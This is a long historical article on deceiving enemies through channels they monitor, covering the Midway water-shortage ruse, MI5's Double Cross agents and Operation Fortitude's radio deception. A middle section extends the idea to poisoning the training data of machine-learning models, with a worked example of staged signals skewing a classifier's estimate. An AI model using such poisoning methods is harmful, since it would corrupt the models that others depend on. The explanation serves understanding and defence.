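# Deceiving an enemy through channels it is known to monitor, from the Double Cross agents to poisoned training data

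## How a channel the enemy reads can be used to deceive

Deception through a monitored channel means sending false information over a channel because an enemy is listening to it. A government that finds its radio traffic or couriers under watch can stop using them, or it can keep using them and decide what the enemy hears. Armies and intelligence services did this on a large scale in the Second World War. The idea now also applies where intercepted messages are used to train computer models as well as to inform analysts. The deceiver is the party that puts false material into its own monitored communications, and the collector is the party that monitors the channel and uses what it gathers.

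The American "AF" message of May 1942 is a small, complete example. US Navy codebreakers had solved enough of the main Japanese naval code to know that Japan planned a large attack in June on a place it called AF. The Navy's codebreaking centres in the Pacific believed AF was Midway, an American island base northwest of Hawaii. Some analysts in Washington thought Samoa, the US west coast or Hawaii itself more likely. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, could not risk his few ships on a guess, according to *Water Shortage* (2021), a short account by the NSA, the US codebreaking agency.

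Jasper Holmes, an analyst at Pearl Harbor who knew about Midway's water supply from his time at the University of Hawaii, proposed a way to test whether "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. The Navy would use an undersea cable from Hawaii, which the Japanese could not listen to, to tell the Midway garrison to send a radio message in plain English reporting that its plant for making fresh water had broken down. A colleague guessed that the Japanese on Wake Island would pick up the message and pass it to Tokyo. On 22 May the American station in Melbourne published its translation of a Japanese naval intelligence report that confirmed AF was Midway. The report said the air unit at AF had told Pearl Harbor that it had only two weeks' water left.

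The evidence for this story is good, but the American plan is known only from the memories of men who were there, and they disagreed about whose desk they had been standing at. The Japanese report survives in a contemporary translation. Frederick Parker, a historian of American codebreaking, searched Nimitz's message files for the order to Midway, found nothing, and wrote in *A Priceless Advantage* (1993) that no direct evidence of the ruse existed. Donald Showers, who as a young ensign had sat at the next desk while Holmes and the others discussed it, then sent him an eyewitness account, and Parker corrected himself in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*. The message mainly settled a dispute over what AF meant, since analysts on Corregidor in the Philippines had identified it as early as March.

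Every later case has the same elements as this one. The Americans had good reason to think that the Japanese monitored Midway's radio. They planted content that was false, easy to believe and would do little harm to reveal. They had feedback, meaning evidence of what the collector believed and did, because they could read the Japanese report. They could also arrange the lie over the cable, where the Japanese could not hear them. The case is unusual in that the Navy wanted the Japanese only to repeat the story. Most deceivers want the collector to move ships or divisions, and they use feedback to check whether the lie is working.

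### Closing the channel, leaving it or using it

A deceiver must first find out that the collector can read the channel, and this can take months. In the winter of 1942–43, German submarines kept appearing in the path of Atlantic convoys. On the night of 18 February, the German command rearranged its submarine groups within half an hour, just before a very successful attack on one convoy. American analysts then began to fear that Germany was reading Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British and American navies shared. But spies, aircraft or prisoners could have supplied the same information. To prove the cipher was compromised, the analysts needed a German message whose contents could have come only from a particular Allied dispatch. They found such messages in mid-May, and a new cipher took effect on 10 June. According to the US Navy's history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German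 Naval Communication Intelligence*, officials were reluctant to order a complicated and expensive change without proof, and the leak undoubtedly increased the loss of merchant ships.

Once the deceiver knows, the channel is a compromised channel, and there are three things to do with it.

The obvious response to learning that an enemy reads a channel is to close it. On 22 May 1942 Nimitz warned General Douglas MacArthur that the Japanese were intercepting radio contacts between Allied aircraft and their base at Port Moresby in New Guinea, and MacArthur changed his codes immediately. Changing codes takes work, and it also gives up an advantage, because while the channel is open the deceiver has some idea of what the enemy is learning. An enemy that loses one source will look for another, and the deceiver may not find the new one.

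Closing a channel the enemy reads can still gain far more than it gives up, as Britain found that summer. Colonel Bonner Fellers, the American military attaché in Cairo, was sending Washington long reports on British plans in a code that Italian agents had photographed in the US embassy in Rome. The British codebreakers at Bletchley Park saw German messages quoting a "good source" in Cairo and suspected a spy. On 10 June they deciphered a message that described British training as inferior by American standards, which suggested the source was American. Washington at first replied that it had already replaced the code. Two days later British commandos set out to raid airfields where the Germans were expecting them. New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won — and Almost Lost — the War at El Alamein* attributes the rest of the delay to a commercial radio company, which left the order to change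 codes unsent for a week. The Germans lost the source on about 24 June, just after their general Erwin Rommel had entered Egypt, and at El Alamein his troops ran into a South African division he had not known was there.

The importance of the silence is disputed. In *The Lost Keys to El Alamein*, Flicke blamed it for Rommel's defeat. But Flicke was a German codebreaker who thought highly of codebreaking, and the CIA's editor added a note that the decisive shortage was of tanks and guns.

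Leaving open a channel the enemy reads can be a deliberate policy, though with Naval Cipher No. 3 the result was much the same as negligence. In his foreword to Masterman's *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972), the American wartime intelligence officer Norman Holmes Pearson argued that arresting a spy only spurs the enemy to replace him, so it is often better to watch a known spy and keep him away from anything important. Some true information still reaches the enemy this way, and whoever leaves the channel open has to be confident of controlling how much.

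The third choice is to lie. Two days after Nimitz's warning, MacArthur proposed a radio deception of his own. A seaplane tender and a heavy cruiser steamed around the Coral Sea, northeast of Australia, exchanging the sort of messages an aircraft carrier force would send. Japanese analysts told Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who was on his way to Midway, that an American carrier force was still in the south. The ruse tied up two ships for a small part of the war, and Nimitz probably never learned that it had worked.

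Longer deceptions require the deceiver to supply more true information. Masterman, an Oxford historian who helped run Britain's wartime double agents, thought that a source usually had to report truthfully for a long time before anyone could lie through it.

The possibility of deception can also make collectors doubt accurate reports when nobody is deceiving them. Nimitz wrote in May that he had a fairly good idea of Japanese intentions "unless the enemy is using radio deception on a grand scale". Admiral Robert Theobald, whom he sent to defend Alaska, dismissed accurate reports of the Japanese plan as a ruse and stationed his main force 400 miles south of its base at Kodiak.

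### Overheard channels and controlled ones

The Japanese overheard Midway's radio messages, which were addressed to Americans and were credible because they did not appear to be written for Japanese readers. With a controlled channel, the enemy instead believes that the source, typically a spy, is working for it, when the deceiver writes every message the spy sends. Britain's Double Cross agents, for example, were German spies whom the British security service turned against their employers. Andrew's *MI5 in World War II* puts their number at 120.

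Controlling a source is useful even when the deceiver sends only the truth. The deceiver knows exactly what the collector has received through that source, and the collector's questions can reveal its plans. Masterman pointed out that an enemy that means to land in the southwest of England will not keep asking about defences in the southeast. But a spy who cannot answer the collector's questions loses its confidence, a problem that does not arise with a radio station the collector merely overhears.

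An overheard channel usually carries messages that the deceiver's own side relies on, so a lie in them can mislead that side too. To trick Rommel through Fellers's reports, for instance, the Allies would have had to either misinform Washington as well or let it into the secret. The enemy may also miss the lie. Nimitz estimated in May 1942 that his stations intercepted 60 per cent of the Japanese messages they could have intercepted and that his codebreakers could decode 40 per cent of those, or about one message in four overall. The Americans sent the water report in plain English, so the Japanese at least did not have to decode it.

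### What a collector learns from radio

A radio signal spreads well beyond the station it is meant for, and anyone in range with a suitable receiver can copy it, which is called interception. Recovering the text of an enciphered message is a separate task, called cryptanalysis, and it often fails. Even without reading the messages, an interceptor can learn a great deal by studying who transmits, when, where and how much, which is called traffic analysis.

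Callimahos explains how traffic analysis works in *Introduction to Traffic Analysis*, an NSA primer. A message usually carries call signs identifying the stations, a serial number, the time, its length, and often a mark of urgency. The analyst first plots which stations communicate with each other, then joins these fragments into a larger diagram. For example, if two call signs use the same frequency and their serial numbers interlock, they probably belong to one station working in two networks. Because orders pass down a chain of command, the finished diagram shows which headquarters controls which units. Changes in the volume or pattern of messages can also give warning of a move.

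Japanese analysts nearly upset the American plan for Midway by studying patterns in message traffic. They noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were marked urgent and correctly concluded that an American task force was at sea, but Yamamoto did not pass the warning on to his carriers. Traffic analysis can mislead even when no one is trying to deceive. On 21 May the Americans in Melbourne concluded from traffic patterns, not the text of any message, that Yamamoto would not take direct command of an operation. Shortly afterwards he put to sea with his battleships.

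A deceiver therefore has to imitate radio habits as well as write convincing messages. An invented fleet has to transmit the way a real fleet does, and a real fleet's radio habits may reveal it even when the enemy can't break its cipher.

### Models, training data and labels

Intelligence agencies now collect far more than their analysts can read. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the NSA expects artificial intelligence to speed up tasks that take days or weeks. Much of this software consists of machine-learning models, which are programs that derive their rules from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer.

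In the simplest arrangement, each example has a label, which is the output the model should produce. A collector might take a thousand past days of radio traffic from an enemy division and label each one "preparing to attack" or "not preparing", according to what the division did next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, a little at a time, until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The model can then classify a day that was not among the examples. Because the enemy's habits change, the collector will retrain the model with newer examples. Between trainings, a new intercept ordinarily does not change the model.

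In the main part of its training, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word of a text. Because the text itself contains the answer, this training needs hardly any labels, but it does need an enormous quantity of text, which intercepted conversations can provide. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, an investigation published in March 2025 with Local Call and the Guardian, found that Israel's Unit 8200 was training such a model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly by surveillance. One security source gave the example of a caller telling somebody to come outside because he is waiting by the school. The source said that an analyst has no use for that call, but that it is "gold" for the model. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish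 whether the army had used it. Even so, the case shows that a collector may have a reason to keep conversations that its analysts would once have ignored.

### A false belief and a false rule

The lies told in May 1942, that Midway was short of water and that a carrier force was in the Coral Sea, each planted a belief about one event. Such a belief is useful to the deceiver only for a while. A lie can also teach a rule, which the collector will keep applying to events the deceiver has not yet planned. The Japanese analysts who counted urgent messages followed the rule that a burst of urgent traffic means ships are sailing, and it served them well. If the Americans had spent the spring sending such bursts from Pearl Harbor with every ship at anchor, the same analysts might have learned to ignore them.

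People learn rules too, but training a model produces only rules. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) contrasts propaganda, which has to reach people and persuade them, with data poisoning, which deliberately corrupts what a model learns from. The person a poisoned model misleads may never see the planted material. The primer's main cases concern public sources such as Wikipedia. They show that planted material can reach a model through such sources, but they are weaker evidence about a collector that picks its training data in secret.

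Suppose a collector has recorded 100 bursts of urgent traffic from an enemy port, and ships sailed after 80 of them. A model that simply counts past cases puts the chance of a sailing after the next burst at 80 per cent. The enemy then stages 100 bursts without sending any ships. If the collector adds them all to its training data with the label "no sailing", the retrained model's estimate falls to 80 in 200, or 40 per cent. If the collector's alarm is set to go off above 50 per cent, the fleet can now leave without triggering it. The labels are all true, but the staged bursts have distorted the model's estimate of how often ships sail after real urgent traffic.

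The result depends on how many of the staged bursts get into the training data. If the collector's stations pick up only 60 of them, the estimate is 80 in 160, exactly on the threshold. If the staff who prepare the data keep just 10, the estimate is 80 in 110, about 73 per cent, and the alarm still works, even if the bursts fooled everyone who heard them. A lie told to a person takes effect once the person believes it, but a lie meant for a model must first get into the training data, and the deceiver will rarely know how the collector selects that data.

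## Britain's controlled German agents, 1939 to 1943

Britain's wartime system of double agents began with Arthur Owens, an electrical engineer whom MI5, the British security service, called SNOW. He worked for a firm with Admiralty contracts and often travelled to Germany on business. In 1936 he became an informant for MI6, the foreign intelligence service. Later that year the British intercepted a letter from him to a Hamburg postbox they knew belonged to the Abwehr, German military intelligence. Owens confessed in December, and for almost three years the authorities let him carry on as a German spy while they read most of his letters.

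In January 1939 the Germans sent SNOW a radio transmitter through the left-luggage office at Victoria Station. The police arrested him when war broke out. MI5 then installed the transmitter in his cell at Wandsworth Prison, and a message went to Hamburg asking for a meeting in Holland. Masterman, who used the files to write an official report on the double agents in the summer of 1945, dated the whole double-agent system from that message. The radio contact also helped the codebreakers. The radio operator supervising SNOW noticed that the Hamburg station was also sending to a ship off Norway. SNOW's code was the basis of several other Abwehr codes, and knowing it made them easier to read.

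### How Britain came to control the spies

At first MI5 could not hope to control more than a few agents, because it was too easy to enter the country. Early in 1940 a German came from the Low Countries to negotiate the sale of a patent bandage, and a spy could have done the same. Germany's conquests that May and June closed such routes. Anyone arriving legally now had to come through Sweden or Portugal, and MI5 could examine the few who did. The Abwehr's Hamburg station, which ran most of the spying on Britain, also lost the neutral cities where its agents had come to report.

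The Germans now had to land spies by parachute or small boat, and they did it hurriedly because they were planning an invasion. More than 25 arrived between September and November 1940, by Masterman's count. They typically carried about £200, enough to last until the German army was expected to arrive, and radio sets that few of them could have made work without British help. The Abwehr had based their forged identity cards on details supplied by SNOW, so MI5 knew what to look for. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001), a US Air Force study citing the official British history, instead counts 21 agents sent ahead of the invasion, of whom 20 gave themselves up or were captured and one killed himself. The suicide was presumably Ter Braak, who took lodgings in Cambridge that November. He seems never to have reached Germany by radio, and he died when his money ran out.

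MI5 could use a captured parachutist only if it caught him before he had reported home, few people had seen the capture, he agreed to cooperate, and MI5 understood his code. TATE, who landed in September 1940, met all these conditions and stayed in touch with Hamburg until the day before the city fell in May 1945. His friend SUMMER half-strangled a guard in January 1941 and made for the coast on a motorcycle with a canoe tied to it. He could have exposed all the other agents if he had got home, but the motorcycle broke down.

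By then the agents needed more information than informal arrangements could provide. An agent whom the Germans asked about an aircraft factory had to give some answer, and MI5 should not decide alone whether to reveal the factory's location. In September 1940 the intelligence directors of the army, navy and air force, with senior men from MI5 and MI6, formed the W Board to take responsibility for such decisions. The board's working sub-committee, called the Twenty Committee because the Roman numeral XX is a double cross, first met on 2 January 1941.

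Masterman chaired the committee, which met every week until May 1945. It approved or rejected what the agents would send, while a section of MI5 called B.1.a ran them from day to day, usually with about five case officers. The committee had no charter, and it was never clear whether its chairman answered to MI5 or to the W Board.

### What the system was for

Masterman listed seven aims:

1. to control as much of the German spy system in Britain as possible;
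2. to catch new spies when they appeared;
3. to learn about the people and methods of the German secret service;
4. to learn about its codes and ciphers;
5. to work out German plans from the questions the agents received;
6. to influence those plans through the answers;
7. to deceive the Germans about British plans.

In the autumn of 1940 the Germans asked their agents about coastal defences and the location of food depots, which an invading army would need to know. By the following spring they were asking about rations and prices, and MI5 concluded that they had turned from invasion to blockade.

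Such evidence helps only if somebody acts on it. In August 1941 the Germans sent TRICYCLE, a Yugoslav double agent, to the United States with a list of questions, about a third of them on Hawaii. They wanted sketches of airfields there and of the docks at Pearl Harbor. The FBI also had the list. Masterman later thought the list was a clear warning of the Japanese attack and regretted that MI5 had not pressed the point, though he was writing with hindsight.

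He reckoned that Germany had six main sources of information about Britain: aerial reconnaissance, intercepted radio, prisoners of war, neutral embassies, agents, and what it had learned before 1940 and kept up to date from newspapers. The double agents gave Britain control of only one of the six. The other five limited what an agent could say, since a German aircraft might photograph an airfield the agent had described.

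### The working rules

No message went to the enemy without written approval from someone competent to give it. If the Germans asked about the airfield at Northolt, for instance, MI5 would collect what a spy could have seen there and submit it to the Air Ministry, which might strike out three-quarters of it. MI5 then had to turn the rest, plus some invented details, into a convincing report and get that approved too.

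To earn German trust, an agent sent true reports, known as build-up material, for months or years. In early 1942 the army command responsible for defending Britain complained that the agents might be giving away too much good information. It suggested that Britain consider abandoning them and leaving the Germans to build a new network from nothing. Masterman replied that many agents had won German trust without giving away anything especially secret. He was judging his own work, but he also recorded cases where the British could not supply enough suitable material. The Germans asked FATHER, a Belgian pilot, such expert questions about aircraft that the British could not find answers both safe and plausible, and posted him overseas in 1943. The Germans lost interest in another agent, GIRAFFE, because MI5 had too little to give him.

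A staged event could also strengthen the Germans' trust in an agent. In the autumn of 1941 the Germans stopped communicating with MUTT and JEFF, two saboteurs they had landed in Scotland, for more than a month. MI5 arranged a small fire at a food store in Wealdstone, near London, so that the newspapers would report sabotage. The officers were nearly arrested by a local policeman and had trouble waking the two elderly fire guards to get them out of the way. The fire restored the Germans' confidence in MUTT and JEFF.

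Running the double agents took people as well as information. One parachutist might need a case officer, a radio operator, two guards and a housekeeper. The Germans covered part of the cost by paying their supposed spies about £85,000 over the war.

As far as it could, MI5 had its agents live the lives they claimed to be living. If an agent was told to report on factories in Wolverhampton, he or someone in his place went there and looked at them as nervously as a real spy would. British interrogators knew that invented details could expose a false story. They would ask a man who claimed to have escaped through France about the ferry at a river that had only a bridge, and he would show he was lying by describing the ferryman.

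A good cover story also gave an agent reasons for not knowing things. In July 1941 the Germans paid TRICYCLE in dollars, believing that a theatrical agent in London would give TATE £20,000 in return. The London payment was fictitious, and the British kept the dollars. But the Germans now thought TATE had enough money to travel anywhere, so he had no excuse for leaving their questions unanswered. MI5 therefore invented a farm job for him, which he could leave only on occasional weekends.

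The committee also compared the agents' reports with each other. The Germans might distrust two agents who contradicted each other on something easy to check, but reports that matched too closely would look as if one person had written them. It was often safer to divide a false story among several agents and let the Germans put it together. Keeping track of who had said what required extensive records, and SNOW's file ran to 35 volumes.

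The British were surprised to find that the Germans almost never recruited the promising men put in their way, yet defended their own recruits against nearly any evidence. Masterman's explanation was that any Abwehr officer could recruit and run an agent, and the officer's standing, and probably his income, depended on that agent's reputation. He therefore had a strong reason to defend the agent if Berlin grew suspicious. MI5 tested this by accident with SCRUFFY, a Belgian seaman whose messages it made clumsy on purpose so that the Germans would spot the deception and think the British bad at it. The Germans went on trusting him. Evidence gathered after the war supported Masterman's explanation by showing that some Abwehr officers had preferred a disloyal agent to none.

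### Decrypts as feedback

Questions and payments gave the British some idea of how far the Germans trusted an agent, but codebreaking gave them much better feedback. According to HistoryNet, a popular history publisher, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park were starting to read the Abwehr's pencil-and-paper ciphers by April 1940. By the end of 1941 Dillwyn Knox had also solved the version of the Enigma cipher machine that the Abwehr used between its stations.

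An agent might report to an Abwehr officer in Madrid, who would encipher the report and radio it to Berlin. Bletchley intercepted and deciphered the radio message, so the British could see whether the officer had forwarded the report, what he had said about it, and sometimes what orders followed. Because MI5 had written the original report, the codebreakers sometimes already knew part of the text they were trying to recover. The decrypts also gave warning of new agents, and led directly to the capture of seven of the 23 sent to Britain in 1941.

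The most valuable agent was Juan Pujol García, later GARBO, a Spaniard who disliked both fascism and communism. He offered to spy for Britain in January 1941, but British officials turned him away. He then offered himself to the Germans in Madrid, meaning to deceive them, and in July set off for England with their money and secret ink, but stopped in Lisbon. For nine months he wrote reports there as if from England, using a guidebook, a map, an old railway timetable and three invented sub-agents. The Germans believed him, even though he could not convert pence into shillings and told them that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. They refused the same kind of volunteer when MI5 supplied one. The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations* points out that double agents did not usually set themselves up alone, as Pujol did.

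Early in 1942 Pujol reported that a convoy was about to leave Liverpool for Malta. According to HistoryNet, Bletchley deciphered the Abwehr message relaying his report on 2 April, and almost immediately German units received orders by naval Enigma to intercept the ships. Masterman wrote that Pujol had invented the convoy. If so, the orders must have come from his report, by the same reasoning that exposed the leak in Naval Cipher No. 3.

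Pujol, however, wrote in his own account, *Imaginary convoy*, that a real convoy was leaving Liverpool for Malta, though its date and number of ships did not quite match those in his report. If so, another source could have prompted some of the German activity. He also called the report his third message, while Tavares counts it as his thirty-ninth. Masterman is probably more reliable, because he worked from the files three years after the event.

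The British smuggled Pujol to England on 24 April. There he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, gradually increased the number of his imaginary sub-agents to 27 or 28. One of the original three was supposed to live in Liverpool, where he would certainly have seen ships gathering for the landings in North Africa that November. So MI5 invented a fatal illness for him and put a death notice in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to his widow.

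MI5's *Agent GARBO* cites the official history's judgement that GARBO's network sent the Germans in Spain so much material that they stopped trying to get anyone else into Britain. In 1943 the Germans also gave him a cipher that some of their secret-service stations were using.

Decrypts could not always show whether the Germans believed a deception. In 1941 a double agent passed them a folder of false papers through the Spanish embassy, meant to draw their bombers away from towns and on to airfields. The British did not learn how the papers had been received until 1945, when they captured a German Air Ministry file. Its author had accepted the papers as genuine and called the airfields of southeast England the weak point of the Royal Air Force. The file is good evidence that an analyst believed the papers, but much weaker evidence that the bombers changed their targets.

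### The arithmetic of trust

A simple calculation shows why build-up material is worth supplying. Suppose a German analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain British division has moved to a port. An agent reports that it has. The analyst has checked 18 of this agent's earlier reports and found them all true.

The analyst should allow for the agent being wrong. A standard estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the agent's record, which gives 19 right out of 20, or 95 per cent. The chance of this report is therefore 0.95 if the division has moved and 0.05 if it has not. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, 19, which measures how strongly the report should shift the analyst's belief. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 19 gives 19 to 4, or about 83 per cent.

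Suppose the analyst also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the British control the agent and would send this report no matter where the division was. Each figure then becomes a weighted average of its value if the agent is honest and its value if the agent is controlled.

| | Chance of the report if the division moved | Chance of the report if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report |
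|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suspicion | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 83% |
| 20% chance of control | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.96 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24 | 4 | 50% |

More true reports would hardly help. If suspicion stayed at 20 per cent, even a perfect record of any length could not push the ratio above 5, or the belief above 56 per cent. The deceiver gains more by keeping suspicion low than by adding another hundred true reports.

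The calculation assumes that every level of reliability was equally likely before any checks, and that the checks were sound and independent, so 18 facts copied from one newspaper would not count as 18 checks. It also assumes that the agent is as reliable about divisions as about the smaller matters already checked, and that he is as likely to report a move that did not happen as to miss one that did. If the analyst thought the British would report a move only when there had been none, the ratio would drop to about 3.2 and the belief to 44 per cent.

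A perfect record can be a reason for suspicion. If an honest source's reliability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, its chance of getting 18 reports out of 18 right is 1 in 19, whereas a deceiver sending only true reports to build trust is certain to get them all right. An analyst who initially put the chance of deception at just over 1 per cent should therefore put it at 20 per cent after the eighteenth true report.

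Soviet intelligence made a mistake of this kind about its five Cambridge-educated spies, one of whom, Anthony Blunt, joined MI5 in June 1940. The five supplied so much information that it seemed too good to be true. In 1943, according to Andrew, Moscow decided that they were part of a British double cross. It did not accept that their information was genuine until a few months before D-Day.

### How much Britain controlled

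Masterman claimed that between the fall of France and the Allied return there in 1944, the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". At the start of 1941, he and his colleagues had only begun to suspect that they had this control. They feared that undiscovered spies might contradict the double agents, so they kept their early lies small. He later thought they had been too cautious. Tavares repeats a claim that Britain controlled every German agent in England by August 1940, which is too early because most of the parachutists had not yet landed and Ter Braak was free in Cambridge that winter.

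SNOW nearly brought the system down in early 1941. He went to Lisbon to meet his German controller and came back with £10,000 of German money, saying that he had admitted everything when the man accused him of working for the British. MI5 never established what had happened, but it thought he had most likely invented the confession, and it closed his case. That July the Germans arranged for TATE to receive £20,000, which supports MI5's view, because SNOW had sent TATE money and a German who believed the confession should have suspected TATE as well.

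Some spying went on outside British control. Spaniards ran a sizeable network in Britain. When the authorities broke it up in February 1942, MI5 lost its best route for passing documents, because one of its double agents had been using the same embassy contact. OSTRO, a German source in Lisbon, sold reports from agents he had invented, and the reports worried the British until the end of the war. The most serious leak came from Blunt, inside MI5, though it went to an ally.

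The success also made Masterman worry that Germany might have done the same to Britain. He considered the Germans at least as skilled at this work, and he did not know what Britain's own agents in Germany had achieved. He answered this worry by arguing that Abwehr officers had let personal interest distort their judgement, and that spying inside an enemy country in wartime is close to hopeless for anyone. The second reason would apply equally to British spies in Germany, so it did little to settle his doubt.

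Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (full)*, by an independent researcher, complains that the official historians said little about the Abwehr's strategy. Elsewhere Coldspur asks whether the Germans gave their spies obviously false identity cards to test how gullible the British were, though it admits the idea may be fanciful. SNOW helped supply the details for the cards, which is a simpler explanation. The site also quotes Guy Liddell of MI5, who in September 1939 wanted the Germans to think British radio security was poor, because otherwise they might wonder how SNOW's messages were getting through.

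At first, controlling the agents did not let Britain influence the movements of German forces. In 1941 MI5 used TATE to advertise a dummy ammunition dump, but no bombers came. Before the North African landings of November 1942, the agents hinted at attacks on Norway and northern France. The landings surprised the Germans completely, but Masterman gave most of the credit to secrecy and a German mistake. The Germans thought the Allies lacked the ships for so large an operation and expected a smaller one, probably at Dakar in West Africa. The agents kept their reputations because a genuine German spy in England could have been deceived by the same British cover plan.

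## The invented army of Operation Fortitude, 1943 to 1944

In the summer of 1943 the Allies tried to hold German divisions in western Europe by threatening invasions they did not intend to carry out. The plan, Cockade, had three parts: Starkey, a landing near Boulogne; Wadham, a landing in Brittany; and Tindall, an attack on Norway. The planners also hoped Starkey would tempt the German air force into a battle over the Channel. On 9 September a real fleet sailed towards Boulogne and turned back. The German command hardly reacted. The Allies had landed at Salerno in Italy that morning, so the Germans already had a real invasion to deal with.

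Starkey could not have worked for long anyway, because the threat ended once the day passed without a landing. In 1944 the planners attached their false invasion to a real one, so that each day without the false landing could look like preparation for it. They also relied less on display and more on an invented list of units, which the Germans could piece together for themselves. The planners could build on an existing German error. Tavares reports that by late 1943 German army intelligence placed 34 divisions in southern England, 11 of which did not exist.

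Cockade also left the Allies in an awkward position, because after six months of advertising a nonexistent invasion threat, they now had to hide a real one. *A Bodyguard of Lies* (Balkoski, 2014) quotes the official historian Michael Howard on this point.

### Two false invasions

The new plan, Bodyguard, covered all of Europe, and Fortitude was the part that dealt with Norway and northern France. An appendix to the Allied invasion plan had already set the aims. The Germans should expect the main landing in or east of the Pas de Calais, the part of France nearest to Dover, and be unsure of the date. After the real landing in Normandy, they should keep as many troops as possible around the Pas de Calais for at least 14 days.

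Fortitude North threatened Norway with a British Fourth Army in Scotland. Its Edinburgh headquarters, its VII Corps at Dundee and three battalions of American Rangers in Iceland were all fictitious. The 52nd Lowland Division was real, and GARBO's sub-agents reported that it was training with crampons. A second double agent, BRUTUS, described the badges of units that did not exist. The Germans had sent BRUTUS, a Polish air force officer, to England in 1942, and he had gone straight to MI5.

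Fortitude South threatened the Pas de Calais, which was a sensible place to invade. Ricklefs points out in *Fortitude South* that it offered the shortest crossing, three large harbours and the shortest road to Germany. Hitler had planned to use the same route in the other direction in 1940. The force supposed to land there was the First United States Army Group (FUSAG), under General George Patton, whom the Germans rated highly.

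Before D-Day, most of the deception about FUSAG concerned where real units were and whom they served under. As those units left for Normandy, invented ones took their places.

| Formation | What it was | What the Germans were to believe |
|---|---|---|
| First Canadian Army | Real, with most of its troops in southeast England | Part of Patton's force for the Pas de Calais |
| US Third Army | Real, and under Patton's command, but mostly far from Kent | Part of the same force, in the southeast |
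| US 6th Armored and 28th Divisions | Real, in Wales and Wiltshire | Near Dover from late April |
| US Fourteenth Army | Notional | A replacement in FUSAG after D-Day |
| British Fourth Army | Notional headquarters with some real troops | First a threat to Norway, later part of FUSAG |
| US 21st Airborne and 59th Infantry Divisions | Notional | Waiting in the southeast for the second landing |

Before D-Day, the Allies wanted the Germans to believe that Patton would attack the Pas de Calais about 45 days after the true date of the invasion. Once the Allies had landed, the Germans were to believe that Normandy was a diversion and that Patton was waiting for them to send their reserves there. When Patton appeared in Normandy, the Allies claimed that Eisenhower had demoted him for his indiscretions and that someone else now commanded the First United States Army Group (FUSAG).

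Several smaller tricks supported the deception. Workmen built dummy landing craft from scaffolding, canvas and oil drums and moored them in the estuaries of southeast England. Allied bombers hit the Calais area harder than Normandy. The British sent a captured German general, Hans Cramer, home by way of Sweden because he was ill. Before he left, they drove him through the real invasion force in southern England and told him that Dover was just over the hill. On the night of the landing, aircraft flying in slow loops dropped strips of foil so that German radar would show a fleet crossing to the Pas de Calais at eight knots.

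### Imitating an army group by radio

In an army group, divisions report to a corps, corps to an army and armies to the group, so most headquarters work on at least two radio networks, one with their superiors and one with their subordinates. On an ordinary day they send messages about training, supplies and staffing. Exercises produce bursts of traffic, which are of a recognisable kind when the exercise is a practice landing.

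The Germans were good at reading these patterns. Praun, the general who headed German army signals from 1944, explained after the war in *German Radio Intelligence* what his listeners had looked for. The order in which stations reported to a network could reveal who commanded whom. Small personal matters could be just as useful. In the spring of 1944, an American airborne division disappeared from the radio traffic in southern Italy. About three weeks later, a new network in England carried a message about a paternity suit that a girl in the United States had brought against a soldier, and his shipment number matched the missing division's code. The radio traffic of an invented division therefore had to include habits and personal details as well as show the division's place in the hierarchy.

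The radio part of the FUSAG story was called Quicksilver II, and its first messages went out on 24 April 1944. Signallers first recorded the radio traffic of real exercises on magnetic wire, a forerunner of tape. They studied how a practice landing sounded, wrote a script for one that had never happened, and recorded themselves sending the messages. A specially equipped truck then broadcast the recording. One truck could transmit six signals at once, enough to stand for a division, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Quicksilver II*. With these trucks, the small British 5th Wireless Group could imitate a corps of 45,000 men.

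The American 3103rd Signal Service Battalion transmitted live instead. Its 17 radio teams, at 13 places in southeast England, together sent an average of 230 false messages a day.

Such modest numbers could be convincing because traffic analysis relies on who calls, when and for how long, and a script could set all three. If a notional corps ordered a move at noon, its divisions had to acknowledge the order soon afterwards, and a division that had supposedly moved had to come back on the air from its new camp. The wording of the messages mattered less. English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard* describes British and Canadian signallers in the tunnels under Dover Castle working eight-hour shifts around the clock, seven days a week, sending coded messages that they could not read. Other stations sent some messages in plain language, as real armies do.

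The location of a transmitter also mattered, because the Germans could take bearings on it. The British believed the Germans could locate a headquarters to within five miles in a few hours. An error of that size probably helped the deceivers, since six signals from one truck could pass for six stations a few miles apart, but the truck still had to be in the right district.

The operators also had to hide the departure of real troops. When a division left for its port, it stopped transmitting, and a small deception unit kept sending the division's usual traffic from the old camp. Meanwhile, the real invasion force in the southwest was also transmitting, so the Germans were hearing a mixture of genuine and fake messages.

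The agents' reports had to agree with all this. In late April GARBO reported that the 6th Armored and 28th Divisions had moved to the Dover area. BRUTUS, supposedly a liaison officer at FUSAG's headquarters, reported the same a few days later. Agents could also report details that an intercept could not provide, such as a badge, a rumour or a reason for the move.

By D-Day the agents' side of the deception depended heavily on these two men. MI5 shut down the radio link of another trusted agent, TRICYCLE, in mid-May because the Germans had arrested an officer who knew enough to expose him. It also decided to drop an agent called TREASURE after she admitted hiding from MI5 the signal she could have used to warn the Germans that she was under British control.

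### GARBO's message of 9 June

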